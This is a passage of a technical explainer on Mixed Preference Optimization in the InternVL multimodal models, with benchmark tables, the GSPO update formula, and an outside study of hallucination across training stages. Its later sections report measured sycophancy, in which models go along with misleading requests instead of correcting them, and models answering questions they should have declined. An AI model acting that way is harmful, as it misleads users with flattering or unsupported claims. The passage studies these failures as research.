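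The POPE results for InternVL2-8B suggest one way MPO can reduce hallucination. Before MPO, the model scored 86.9 with direct answers but only 82.9 with CoT, so writing out its reasoning led it to make more mistakes about what was in the picture. After MPO, it scored 87.0 with direct answers and 88.1 with CoT. Since the direct-answer score hardly changed, MPO seems mainly to have stopped the written reasoning from causing mistakes, rather than making the model much better at recognising objects.

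*INTER* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), an independent study by a team from Alibaba and several universities, tested a way of reducing hallucinations in the 8-billion-parameter MPO model without further training. The method identifies the most important words in a response as the model generates it, then makes the choice of those words depend more on the combination of image and question. It outperformed other sampling methods on six benchmarks with this model. The result shows that the model still made avoidable mistakes after MPO, but not whether MPO had made them more or less common, because the comparison is between ways of sampling from the same model.

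The InternVL team's main benchmark results are not fully independent, because the team uses the set of tests from the OpenCompass leaderboard, and Shanghai AI Laboratory develops both OpenCompass and InternVL. But the benchmarks and testing code are public, so others can repeat the tests.

### Reasoning is not the same as human values

The InternVL team used preference training to make the model better at reasoning about images. None of the eight benchmarks measures whether it refuses dangerous requests, treats people fairly or gives answers that people prefer. A higher average therefore does not show that the model is better aligned with human values, even though developers often use DPO for that purpose.

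The training data could also have made the model less safe. In the answer-key pairs, a response that declines to answer or admits uncertainty counts as dispreferred because it contains no final answer. This is sensible for a geometry problem with a known solution, but a model that learns to always answer might do so when it should say that the image lacks the necessary information. The eight benchmark scores can't rule this out, so a developer who wants to use the model where safety matters would need to test for this separately.

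### MPO in InternVL3

The team kept MPO for InternVL3, released in 2025. Zhu and colleagues compared each model before and after MPO on seven reasoning benchmarks, five of them mathematical.

| Model | Average without MPO | Average with MPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B | 24.6 | 25.1 | +0.5 |
| InternVL3-2B | 30.7 | 32.4 | +1.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 41.4 | 44.3 | +2.9 |
| InternVL3-9B | 41.6 | 43.1 | +1.5 |
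| InternVL3-14B | 46.2 | 49.9 | +3.7 |
| InternVL3-38B | 48.3 | 52.8 | +4.5 |
| InternVL3-78B | 50.5 | 54.6 | +4.1 |

InternVL3's gains are larger than most of those for InternVL2.5, but the benchmarks are different and cover only reasoning, which MPO is meant to improve. The average can also depend heavily on one test. The 38-billion-parameter model gained 13.1 points on DynaMath, about 40% of its total improvement.

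MathVista scores fell for the two smallest models, by 1.4 and 2.0 points, and rose for all the others. One possible reason is that the new responses in the preference pairs were too unlike what the smallest models would generate. All seven models trained on the same data, and the 8-, 38- and 78-billion-parameter models generated those responses. But the 14-billion-parameter model generated none of them either and still gained 3.7 points on average. MMMU scores again barely improved, with changes between −1.3 and +0.8 points.

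It is unclear how much of InternVL3's gain from MPO came from the training algorithm and how much from the new responses used in training. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to the algorithm because the MPO data were a subset of the SFT data. The models had seen the questions before, but the team generated new responses to them after SFT, and for the smaller models some of these came from a much stronger model. The test on InternVL2-8B showed that imitating good new responses can bring a large gain by itself, but there is no similar test for InternVL3.

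MPO also accounted for a fairly small part of the improvement between the two generations. On the same seven benchmarks, InternVL2.5-8B averaged 32.8 without MPO. Other changes, including a different language model and better training data, had therefore added 8.6 points, and MPO added another 2.9.

Zhu and colleagues improved the results further by having InternVL3-8B generate eight responses to each question and using VisualPRM, a separate model that scores each step of a solution, to select the best one. This raised the average by 5.9 points, from 44.3 to 50.2, about twice the gain from MPO, but required eight times as many responses. For the 78-billion-parameter model, the same procedure added only 1.9 points, less than half that model's gain from MPO.

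### MPO before online training in InternVL3.5

The next generation of InternVL used MPO to prepare the model for online reinforcement learning. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *InternVL3.5*, call this combination Cascade RL. After SFT, the model trains with MPO on stored responses, then on its own new responses with Group Sequence Policy Optimisation (GSPO), a method related to GRPO.

GSPO uses GRPO's comparison with the group's average and measures the difference in units of the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses to a question earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the correct ones have an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Like PPO, GSPO clips large updates, but it uses one ratio for the whole response:

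$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the response $y_i$. Taking the root removes most of the effect of length. If each token in a 300-token response becomes 0.1% more likely, the whole response becomes 35% more likely, but $s_i$ is only 1.001. The team used GSPO without a reference model, so nothing in this stage directly keeps the policy close to its starting point.

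The InternVL3.5 team had three reasons for running MPO first:

- **Cost.** Models of different sizes can share one set of stored responses, whereas in online training each model has to write its own.
- **Stability.** Online training was more stable when it began with a stronger model.
- **Final performance.** Models that had been through MPO needed fewer online steps to reach a higher score.

MPO has a smaller role here than in InternVL2.5, where it was the last stage of training. The team accepts that offline methods generally have a lower maximum performance than online ones, and uses MPO to get most of the improvement with little compute.

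InternVL3.5-8B scored 73.4 on MMMU, compared with 62.7 for InternVL3-8B, but this difference does not isolate the effect of Cascade RL because the newer model also has a different language model, Qwen3-8B, and its SFT data included long worked solutions from a large reasoning model.

### Hallucination after each stage

In an outside study, *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested InternVL3.5 after each stage of training. They used 2,170 questions about images to measure how often models made unsupported claims. These are the overall rates for three model sizes, and lower is better.

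| Model | Pretraining | SFT | MPO | Online RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 40.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 42.2% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 40.8% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 41.4% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.2% | 37.5% | 38.1% | 38.8% |

MPO made almost no difference overall. It did little harm, but it did not reduce hallucination, although the HallusionBench and POPE results for earlier models suggested it might.

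The stages differed more on sycophancy, which here means going along with a misleading request instead of correcting it.

| Model | Pretraining | SFT | MPO | Online RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 18.5% | 26.5% | 28.0% | 36.5% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 24.5% | 30.5% | 31.0% | 39.0% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 12.5% | 22.0% | 24.0% | 22.0% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 26.5% | 24.5% | 27.5% | 33.5% |

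MPO raised the failure rate at all four model sizes, but only by 0.5 to 3 points. Every rate is a multiple of half a point, which suggests the test had about 200 questions, so these increases amount to between one and six extra failures. Online training raised the rate by 6 to 8.5 points at three sizes and lowered it by 2 points at the fourth.

Zhou and colleagues blame the increase on reinforcement learning that rewards models for being helpful. This explanation doesn't fit InternVL3.5 very well, because Cascade RL was meant to improve its reasoning. Training a model to reach an answer on every question could have a similar effect, since it gives the model little practice at challenging the question. But the study does not test this, and the exception at 30 billion parameters shows the increase is not inevitable.

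All four models failed at least 99% of the time on questions they should have declined to answer, at every stage, including before MPO. Preference training therefore neither caused nor fixed this problem in InternVL3.5. The study did not include InternVL2.5-8B-MPO, which used different data and a different language model, so its failure rates could be higher or lower.
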